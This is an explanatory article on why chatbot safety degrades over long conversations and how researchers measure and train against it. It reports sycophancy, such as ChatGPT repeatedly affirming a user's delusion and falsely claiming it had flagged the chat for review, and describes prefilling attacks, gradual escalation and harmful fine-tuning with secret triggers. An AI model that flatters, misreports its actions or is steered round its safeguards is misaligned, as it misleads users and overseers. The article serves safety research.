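# Training language models to stay safe throughout long conversations

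## What does it mean for a chatbot's safety to last through a whole conversation?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Before release, developers also train these models to behave safely, for instance by refusing requests for dangerous instructions or pointing a suicidal user towards a crisis line. Much of this training deals with a single request and reply. But people talk to chatbots for hours, and a model that answers the first message safely may give an unsafe answer to the two-hundredth.

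A chatbot's safety lasts through a conversation if a request that would get a safe reply at the first turn (one user message and the model's reply) is about as likely to get one at the fiftieth, whatever the user and the chatbot have written in between. Drift is a rise in the chance of unsafe behaviour as a conversation grows longer. Unsafe behaviour includes more than giving out forbidden information. A chatbot that comes to feed a user's delusions over several weeks has also drifted, even if no single reply breaks an obvious rule.

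### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains that the model uses a mechanism called attention to score how relevant other tokens are and give more weight to information from those with high scores.

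A conversation reaches the model as one long text. A formatting tool called the chat template joins the messages and marks who wrote each of them, and every later stage of training relies on that format, according to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. The text often opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. If s stands for the system prompt, u for the user's messages and r for the replies, the model draws its third reply from the distribution

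P(r₃ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃).

The model's first two replies, r₁ and r₂, are on the right-hand side along with everything the user wrote, so a poor second reply is part of the input for the third.

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people chat. Apart from chance in how tokens are picked and whatever the product around the model does, any difference in the model's behaviour between the first turn and the fiftieth must come from the context. Text alone can change behaviour a good deal. Türkoğlu recounts an early demonstration in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without examples and 71.2% with worked examples in its context. Researchers call this in-context learning.

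### How training shapes the replies

Pre-training, the long first stage, produces a model that continues text, but it does not make the model helpful or safe. Developers shape the model's behavior afterwards, mostly with three methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write good answers to requests, and training raises the probability of each answer, token by token, given the request. The user's words serve only as context, since the model should learn to answer users rather than imitate them. A textbook preview from the publisher Manning describes two options for examples with several turns. Developers can train on every reply the model makes, or on the last reply alone, with the earlier ones used only as context.

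Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The common version, direct preference optimisation, keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference. It measures how much the probability of each reply has changed from the copy's, and trains the model to raise the preferred reply's probability more than the rejected one's, relative to the copy. The comparison with the copy keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour while it learns to favour the preferred replies.

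In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the scorer is a second network trained on people's rankings to predict which answers they would like. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting what data went into a model, describes a popular variant of reinforcement learning that saves computation by dropping the critic, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect.

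All of these methods adjust the probability of a reply given its context, and they can directly teach a model how to reply only in the contexts that appear in training. If a model is trained on ten thousand dangerous requests, each at the very start of a conversation, the training directly adjusts P(r₁ | s, u₁) but not P(r₅₀ | everything before it). The model may still behave well at the fiftieth turn, because neural networks generalise, but its training didn't include a test of this.

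### Why safety might weaken as the conversation grows

The simplest explanation is that training data contains few long conversations. Single requests are more convenient because an annotator can judge a request and a reply in a minute, and the same list of requests works for any model. In a real conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so a script written around one model may make little sense with another. The number of possible contexts also multiplies with every turn, and no dataset covers more than a small fraction of them.

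Training data for multi-turn safety can be small and uniform. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over several turns, trained every method it compared on the same 400 harmful requests, each with a preferred safe reply and a rejected one. The 400 safe replies contained only 222 distinct refusals, with a median length of 14 words. None of the data came from multi-turn conversations, and the paper explicitly assumes that what models learn from this data carries over to longer exchanges. For models that handle images as well as text, *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports a lack of open training data for dialogue safety that others could scale up. Large companies hold far more data than academic groups but publish little about its make-up.

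Early evidence on whether the lesson carries over is mixed at best. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which also studied models that take images, found that models with single-turn safety training looked safe on isolated questions but did much worse when later prompts were adapted to their replies.

The feedback that companies collect can also be limited to the short term. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it four days later because it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. In an explanation reproduced in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users can approve of a flattering reply when they read it, though the harm may appear only after many similar replies.

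Another explanation is that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. Pre-training rewards continuations that fit what came before, and in most human writing a speaker who has agreed five times goes on agreeing. Through in-context learning, earlier replies can also serve as examples of how to answer, good or bad, so a model that has praised an idea for forty turns has forty examples of praise in its context. In practice, chatbots in long conversations can find it difficult to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory and to correct course, according to Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic. She said this in a New York Times investigation summarised in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025). The explanation is plausible and fits how the models work, but Askell's remark is expert opinion and doesn't measure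 the effect.

The explanation backed by the most detailed early experiment is that instructions at the start of the context lose influence. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to always reply in French and the other to be very happy. After eight rounds, the researchers went back through the conversation. At each round they replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer between 0 and 1, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be in French. They wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations. Both models they tested, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, drifted from their instructions within the eight rounds, and Llama 2 even began to follow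 its partner's instructions. The team also ran the test with no system prompt for the partner and ruled out the partner's instructions as the source of the drift.

To look for a mechanism, they measured the share of the model's attention that went to the system prompt. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention had simply spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen smoothly throughout the conversation. Using a simplified mathematical model, they showed how the user's words could cause these drops by introducing new directions, while the language model's own words stay close to the directions set by the prompt.

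Li and colleagues then tried increasing the chatbot's attention to the prompt. Their method raises the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and reduces the other shares so that the total stays the same. With a power of one half, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The chatbot followed its instructions better but was somewhat less accurate on a general knowledge test. This result is consistent with fading attention causing drift but doesn't prove it, because extra attention to an instruction might help even if drift had another cause. Li and colleagues called the link a hypothesis, and they ultimately attributed drift to the mismatch between training on single rounds and use in open-ended dialogue.

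These models are now old, and the instructions were mostly about things like language and format. The experiment also tested rules in the system prompt, which can lose attention because they sit at a particular place in the text. Refusals learned in safety training are stored in the model's weights instead. Fading attention could therefore explain why a chatbot stops following an operator's instruction to avoid medical advice, but it explains much less well why a model would lose a habit it learned in training. Researchers have since studied that habit directly by measuring movement away from the assistant character inside the network.

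The explanations can all be true at once, but they require different fixes. If long conversations are missing from the training data, developers should add them. If the model tends to follow the pattern of its earlier replies, it needs practice at departing from it. If instructions lose influence as the conversation goes on, developers might add reminders or change how the model's attention works, without any new training.

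### Drift without an attacker, and with one

Unprompted drift is drift in a conversation where nobody is trying to break the model's rules. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered an enormously powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged the belief throughout. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and analysed them. They run to more than a million words (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*), and the conversation took 300 hours, according to Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation…*).

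Brooks kept asking whether ChatGPT was flattering him. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that he had started with thought experiments, and that when he repeatedly asked for confirmation, ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to warn government agencies about security holes. He broke free of the belief with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. When he then asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

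Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers, automatic labelling tools that OpenAI had helped develop. According to Futurism, they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Those figures are damning about the conversation as a whole, but they don't establish drift in the strict sense, because an average over a million words doesn't show whether the last week was worse than the first day. Nolan quotes OpenAI's response that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that its handling of distress had since improved. However, his three weeks of conversation came after the April update was withdrawn, which weakens any attempt to blame that update.

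In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, occurred much more often in longer conversations. The researchers suggest that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns. However, romantic messages may also make conversations longer, since the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average after either side sent one. Because all 19 participants reported harm, the study cannot show how often long conversations go wrong in general. Most of the logs came from GPT-4o. The newer GPT-5 also showed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but there were too few of its logs to compare the two models.

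The plainest statement that conversation length itself is a problem comes from OpenAI, which wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, the chatbot at first directs a suicidal user to a hotline, but much later in the conversation it writes a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. The statement is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from the admission and can see far more conversations than any outsider. However, OpenAI gave no figures, so the statement doesn't show how large the effect is or at what length it starts.

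Deliberate escalation is when a user tries to reach forbidden content gradually over several turns. In 2026 Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models from five major developers. It found that every model failed in a non-trivial share of multi-turn attempts, although some did worse on single prompts.

The two problems need separate treatment, since progress on one may do nothing for the other. Someone who escalates has a forbidden goal, and a model can in principle learn to spot it and refuse. Brooks had no such goal. He repeatedly asked whether his mathematics was real, and more refusals would hardly have helped him. He needed an honest no, as much in the third week as in the first hour. The two problems can also occur together. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards,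 then pasted it into one conversation after another. That user was working against the rules and, judging by the log, was also deep in a delusion.

### Two kinds of depth

Researchers often call safety training "shallow" or "deep", words with two easily confused meanings. The established meaning concerns a single reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training acts mainly on a reply's first few tokens, so a reply that starts badly tends to continue badly. Safety is deep in this sense if the model can start a harmful sentence and still turn back before finishing it. The paper allowed that depth might have other dimensions.

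Conversation length is one such dimension. Safety is deep across turns if it lasts through many exchanges, regardless of how each reply begins. A model might have either kind of depth without the other. It could refuse as firmly at the fiftieth turn as at the first, yet continue a harmful answer when someone supplies the opening words. Or it could recover well from a bad opening but gradually start to confirm a delusion over several hundred friendly messages.

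Training for one may help with the other, because in both situations the model has to continue a text that already contains its own mistakes, but in a different direction. The Brooks transcripts show the limits of this resemblance. A reply that opens and closes with praise has no harmful first words to turn back from, and the fault becomes visible only when someone reads the reply alongside the hundreds before it.

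## What would show that training has reduced drift?

Suppose a developer holds several hundred 50-turn conversations with a model, trains it and repeats the test. Before training, 39.5% of the conversations contain at least one unsafe reply; afterwards, only 22% do. The model has become safer, but the result doesn't show that it drifts less, because it may never have drifted.

### Level and slope

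Suppose a model has a 1% chance of an unsafe reply at every turn, regardless of what happened earlier. Its chance of completing 50 turns without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so about 39.5% of its 50-turn conversations contain an unsafe reply, even though the fiftieth turn is as safe as the first. If training halves the chance to 0.5% per turn, the share of failed conversations falls to about 22%. This lowers the level of failure but leaves the slope at zero, where slope means how steeply the chance per turn rises as the conversation goes on.

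Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, keeps the two apart. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine chatbots that had answered an academic question correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change their minds. Let h(t) be the chance that a conversation fails at turn t, given that it hasn't failed earlier. The chance that it is still free of failure after turn t is then

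S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Drift means that h(t) rises. The table compares the steady model with an invented one whose chance of failure starts at 0.04% and rises by 0.04 percentage points every turn. It also shows what happens if training halves the chance of failure at every turn.

| Model | Chance at turn 1 | Chance at turn 50 | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 10 | Failed by turn 50 |
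|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| Steady, halved | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| Climbing | 0.04% | 2% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 40.2% |
| Climbing, halved | 0.02% | 1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 22.6% |

Over 50 turns, the steady and climbing models have almost the same failure rate for whole conversations, so that rate alone can't reveal drift. A method reduces drift only if the chance of failure per turn rises less steeply. Halving the climbing model's chances halves the rise in percentage points, but the last turn is still fifty times as risky as the first. Relative growth is the stricter measure, because any training that makes a model more cautious on every turn will shrink the rise in points. The difference matters most in very long contexts, where even a small rise per turn adds up over many turns.

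Researchers can estimate the slope directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studies when AI agents first take an action that ends a 20-step task, using the equation

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + Xβ.

Each step has its own term αₜ, and X records the experimental conditions. If the training method were entered as one of those conditions, its estimated effect would multiply the odds of failure by the same factor at every step, which is a change in level. To test for a change in slope, a researcher would add a term that lets the method's effect vary with the step.

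Unlike in the table, failures in real conversations aren't independent. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn conversations in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to treat themselves and keeps asking about medication. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Of the 1,350 conversations that opened with a safe reply and had no unsafe reply at the second turn, 224 (about 17%) had their first unsafe reply at the third. Most of the unsafe replies at the third turn came in conversations that already contained one.

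Counting only first failures can make h(t) fall even when no single conversation is getting safer, because fragile conversations fail early and leave the count. This may explain an odd result in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. Models were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user's message differed sharply from the previous one, but less likely when the messages had changed a lot in total. The paper suggests that the models adapt. However, a large total change builds up only in conversations that last, and those may have been less fragile from the start.

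The content of the messages also changes from turn to turn. In the medication test, after a safe first reply, the failure rate at the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on how the user framed the follow-up. The jump in failures between the first two turns therefore reflects both a longer conversation and a different question. A cleaner test would make the same request at turns 1, 10 and 50, with only harmless conversation before the later two.

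Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried another control in *TurnFlow*, a study of how well chatbots keep track of users' changing requirements, not of safety. When a model consistently failed a conversation, they put all the user's facts and the final question into a single message. Many of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the model could do the task and that the conversation had caused those failures.

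### Four ways to run the test

A fixed test conversation, such as the medication test, uses messages written in advance. Every model gets the same words, so any differences in their responses must come from the models, and anyone can repeat the test later. But the user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. If a model refuses at the second turn, the third message may carry on as if it had agreed, which makes it easy to refuse again.

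Fixed tests can also overstate the safety of a model trained on similar conversations. Developers often generate training and test conversations with the same templates or the same language model, so the two sets share a vocabulary, a length and a typical point at which the harmful request arrives. A model can learn to recognise that pattern and refuse when it appears. Its curve on the test will flatten, but it may be no safer than before with a user who approaches the subject differently.

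A simulated user is a second language model that plays a person and answers whatever the tested model writes. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the simulator's model, instructions and settings the same for every chatbot, while the simulator's messages adapt to the chatbot's replies. Simulation lets researchers study unprompted drift over many turns without exposing anyone to harm, provided the simulated users behave like real people.

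Simulated users are so far too easy to talk to. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators that worked from instructions alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves, so tests that rely on them may be too optimistic. For mental health, *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard of realism, since people write to chatbots much more directly than they talk to therapists.

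A simulator can also distort the slope. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of ten models as AI companions, the simulated user ran on a commercial model whose safety filter sometimes cut the conversation off. The filter stopped 111 of 13,000 one-turn conversations and 262 of 13,000 seven-turn ones, and *CompanionSafe* excluded them all. That is only about 2% at seven turns, but if the filter tends to stop the most alarming conversations, a test with much longer ones would miss failures in the long conversations where drift should show.

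An adaptive tester chooses each message to provoke a failure. In a harmless example from *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), 19.2% of conversations fell below the quality threshold with an ordinary simulated user, compared with 82.7% with one that followed probing strategies. A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the tester, so two papers that use different testers can't be compared by their headline numbers.

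Adaptive testers are well suited to testing deliberate escalation, because real users adapt too. But they make it hard to interpret how quickly safety declines over a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that three open models mostly gave safe first replies, but that the share of safe replies fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. Part of any such fall may occur because the tester learns from every reply. Adaptive tests also provide little evidence about unprompted drift.

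In a prefilled conversation, the tested model takes over an existing exchange, often one that has already gone wrong, and must continue it as if it had written the earlier replies. Anthropic tests Claude this way. These tests can cover late, rare situations with little compute and they measure recovery well, but they don't measure how often the model would have gone wrong by itself. For example, a model that goes wrong in 20% of conversations and recovers in 80% of those ends badly in 4% of all conversations. A model that goes wrong in 2% and recovers in half of those ends badly in 1%, but it would look much worse on a prefilled test.

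A prefilled test partly measures the model that wrote the conversation history. Chen and colleagues took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the passing model's conversation up to the final question. The failing model then passed 62.5% of the time. Models that had passed on their own failed 60.4% of the time when they inherited a failing model's conversation. Models that continued their own earlier conversations never changed their result. A low score on a prefilled test may therefore exaggerate the danger for a model that would never have written those replies.

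### Judges, small samples and short tests

Researchers usually have another language model judge the replies, because there can be hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, it will report at least one failure in 39.5% of 50-turn conversations with a perfectly safe model, by the same arithmetic as before. A constant error rate mostly shifts the overall measured failure rate, but a judge that becomes less reliable as the text grows could create a false trend across turns or hide a real one.

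Automatic judges can be too lenient or too strict. Two physicians checked 400 of the medication conversations and found at least one unsafe reply in 70.5% of them, while the automatic judge had found one in 66.0%. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio, the judge was too strict. Of 500 replies, it flagged 43 safe ones as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 were refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest an alternative. With such a judge, a model trained to refuse curtly would look safer than one trained to refuse and offer help, even if both were equally safe.

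Judges can do much worse on unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them barely better than chance across different attacks, models and topics. This result overstates the problem for ordinary tests, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. Still, a new training method changes how a model writes, so an earlier validation of the judge may no longer apply. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and saw up to 9.1% of verdicts flip, beyond the judges' normal variation.

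Unprompted drift is often harder to judge than forbidden content. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on subjective criteria and subtle harms than on explicit ones such as violence. Clinicians were also inconsistent when they rated the safety of simulated mental health conversations for the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), although they were generally stricter than the automatic judge. More encouragingly, the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable dynamics between chatbots and users, agreed with people 86.7% of the time on a set of 90 single replies, close to the 88.9% at which people agreed with each other. Some judges, such as the one in *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a medical safety test, read only the current message and reply. That may be enough to spot a dangerous dose, but it can't show that a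 chatbot has repeatedly agreed with the same false belief.

Many multi-turn tests are also tiny. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a fixed penalty for harmful replies and compared it with an earlier method, Safe RLHF. On 200 single prompts, human reviewers counted 17 failures for the new method and 86 for the old one, which is strong evidence that the new method is safer on single prompts. In the multi-turn test, the new method failed in two of five conversations and the old one in three. The paper calls this "broadly similar performance" and then claims "a consistent edge" for its own method, although the difference is only one conversation. With two failures in five, the new method's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 85%. The test is too small to rank the two methods, and it doesn't measure how the failure rate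 changes as a conversation gets longer.

Larger tests can still provide little evidence. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) used ten tasks with at most eight turns each. A researcher would need about 110 conversations of 50 turns with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 39.5% to 22%. If the conversations stopped after five turns, detecting the same halving of the chance of failure per turn would take about 950 conversations with each model, because so few would fail. Detecting a change in slope usually takes more conversations.

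Short tests can even rank models in the wrong order. After five turns, the climbing model in the table has failed in 0.6% of conversations and the steady one in 4.9%, so the climbing model looks eight times safer. But by turn 50, each further message is twice as likely to make the climbing model fail as the steady one. *SaFeR-Steer* plots survival for ten turns, which is long for this field, and its trained models stay safe for longer than the untrained ones. That is useful evidence about the first ten turns, but not about a conversation as long as Allan Brooks's.

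### A checklist

A claim that training has reduced drift is much more convincing if the study includes:

- Results by turn, with the chance of a first failure as well as the overall rate. *SafeMT* (2025), a test for models that take images, goes part of the way by reporting harmful replies for single prompts and for conversations of two, four, six and eight turns.
- A kind of pressure that was absent from the training data, preferably from a user who reacts to the model.
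- Long harmless conversations as a control. A model that refuses everything after the twentieth turn would show no drift towards unsafe replies, but it would be useless. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scores helpfulness in safe conversations alongside caution in unsafe ones.
- A baseline model that has received the same amount of ordinary training. Extra training of any kind can change how a model behaves in long conversations, and without this comparison the new method may get credit for the additional practice.

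## Can a model be trained to turn back in the middle of a reply?

The idea of training a chatbot to recover from its own bad start comes largely from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that gave "shallow" safety its usual meaning. The paper diagnosed the problem and proposed a remedy that takes little compute. Most later methods for correcting a reply partway through either build on this work or compete with it.

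### The first few words

Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues wanted to know how much of the model's safety depended on those words. The base model, which had been through pre-training but no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing usually go on refusing. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than a few opening words.

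To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token, along the text of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At position k it is

D(k) = Σᵥ P_safe(v | x, h₍<k₎) × log [ P_safe(v | x, h₍<k₎) / P_base(v | x, h₍<k₎) ],

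where x is the request, h₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. The divergence is zero where the two models agree exactly. Suppose there were only two options, a refusing word and a complying one. If the safety-trained model gave the refusing word a 99% chance and the base model gave it 10%, the divergence would be about 2.2. With chances of 2% and 1%, it would be about 0.004.

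For both Llama and Gemma, the safety-trained model's predictions diverged sharply from the base model's at the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were similar afterwards.

An extreme case shows why ordinary tests can miss this. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Training can make the product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. Such a model would pass any test in which it chose its own opening, but it would always complete the harmful answer if someone else supplied the opening in a prefilled reply. In practice, as Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

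The usual training methods leave this gap for different reasons. People who write refusals for supervised fine-tuning refuse from the first word, since nobody naturally writes half a dangerous answer and then breaks off. Reinforcement learning can correct only mistakes the model makes, so the model gets less practice at recovering as it gets better at starting safely. If it opens badly once in 10,000 replies to dangerous requests, a training run with 50,000 such replies will contain about five bad openings.

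### Training on a bad start

The remedy was to write the missing examples artificially. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests. For each one they obtained a harmful reply, h, from a copy of Llama 2 whose safety training they had undone, and a refusal, r, from the original model. A recovery example consists of the request, the first k tokens of the harmful reply and then the refusal. Training minimises

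−log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the refusal. The harmful words serve only as context, so the model learns to turn away from them without learning to write them. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The refusal often cuts in mid-sentence, and the result isn't coherent English. This is why neither human annotators nor the model itself would be likely to produce such an example.

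A model trained only on refusals might start refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and used the original model's answers as the targets. The recovery examples had a weight of 0.2 in the training objective and the harmless ones 0.8. Training took only about 160 updates to the weights, with 16 recovery examples per batch and ten passes through all 256.

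The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. All rows except the last give the attack success rate, which is the share of tests in which GPT-4 gave the reply the worst possible harm score.

| Test | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
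| Text found by automated search, two request sets | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Worst reply across many sampling settings, two request sets | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |
| AlpacaEval, wins against an older OpenAI model | 51.8% | 49.5% |

Training on recovery examples greatly improves how the model handles prefilled replies and reduces general helpfulness only slightly, but prefilled replies are also the test that most resembles the training. The examples helped less against text found by automated search, which still succeeded almost one time in five. These results compare the trained model with the original, and a stricter test would compare it with a copy trained on the same 256 refusals without the bad starts. However, the original already refused nearly all direct requests, so more practice at refusing from the first word is unlikely to explain a drop from 57.0% to 4.5%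 forty tokens into a reply.

Further training could still remove much of the protection. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the original model answered 88.9% of harmful requests and the recovery-trained model answered 55.2%. When the harmful examples taught the models to comply only if a secret trigger appeared, the figures were 90.9% and 80.0%. The protection held up much better after harmless fine-tuning. Training on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised the share of harmful requests the original model answered from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the recovery-trained model ended at 2.1%.

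Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens most, so they also tried protecting those tokens directly. Their second method multiplies each token's influence on the weights by

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_old is the token's probability in the original model and p_new its probability now. If a token has become ten times as likely, its influence falls to about 2% of normal when β is 2, but only to about 89% when β is 0.1. The researchers used larger values of β for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This is useful to a company that fine-tunes models on behalf of customers, since it controls the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can just leave the method out. Combining it with recovery examples brought no consistent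 further gain.

### How far into a reply does the habit reach?

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model than Llama 2 with much longer bad starts. They took a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with recovery examples and supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary model. This is a large improvement, but the model still did not refuse about half the time. The original recipe used bad starts of at most 100 tokens, and the ability to recover seems to carry over only partly to longer ones.

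The training was also easy to undo. When 100 harmful tokens were supplied as the start of its reply, the trained model refused about 90% of the time. After only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data, it refused about 10% of the time. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery examples protect a model during harmless fine-tuning, but they tested ordinary requests, where a model only needs to refuse from the first word. The two experiments also used different models and data, but the most likely explanation for the different results is that harmless training can remove the ability to turn back midway while leaving the opening refusal intact. Developers who add recovery examples would be wise to do so late in training and to test the model again after every later stage.

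Commercial models can have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 supplied tokens. They counted a refusal if certain phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so the test would miss a model that turned back later or steered towards something harmless without an explicit refusal.

### Marking the mistake or erasing it

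A recovery example shows the model one good ending. Preference data can also show it a bad ending to avoid, by pairing two replies that start the same way. Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct course after an unsafe response without removing it. *SAFER* (2025) applies the idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Some of its preferred examples start with a wrong judgement about whether a request is safe, then switch to the right judgement and a safe answer. A model that learns this can catch the mistake before it begins its answer.

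*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a reset token to the model's vocabulary so that it could discard a mistake. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only what comes after it. The discarded text stays in the context while the model writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

Training had two stages. In the first, supervised stage, the model was given the start of an unsafe reply and trained to produce the reset token followed by a safe reply. A safety classifier determined where to cut the unsafe reply, so that the fragment was long enough to be recognisably unsafe. The second stage used direct preference optimisation. In some pairs, an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe reply was preferred to the same unsafe reply without a reset. In others, a safe reply was preferred to one that started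 safely, reset for no reason and became unsafe. Both replies in a pair begin with the same words, so the probabilities of those words cancel out in the comparison and the model isn't rewarded for writing the unsafe start.

The second stage of reset training produced most of the improvement. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies 5.2% of the time after ordinary training on the same data, 4.8% after the supervised stage alone, and 1.5% after both stages. For Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 10.8%, 9.0% and 6.1%. After the supervised stage alone, Llama used the reset token in only 0.2% of its replies, so it left nearly all of its own mistakes uncorrected. Qi and colleagues had obtained large gains from supervised examples alone, but in their main test they supplied the bad start to the reply, whereas in this experiment the model had to recover from mistakes it had made itself. This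 experiment also includes a control that Qi's lacked, a baseline trained on the same data without resets.

After the second stage, Llama reset in 49.9% of its replies to the harmful prompts. The baseline model was unsafe on only about 5% of them, so many resets probably discarded harmless text. Users waited an average of one second longer for the first visible word, and useful text output fell by about 12%. Operators can avoid most of the delay and lost output by making the reset token slightly less likely, with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

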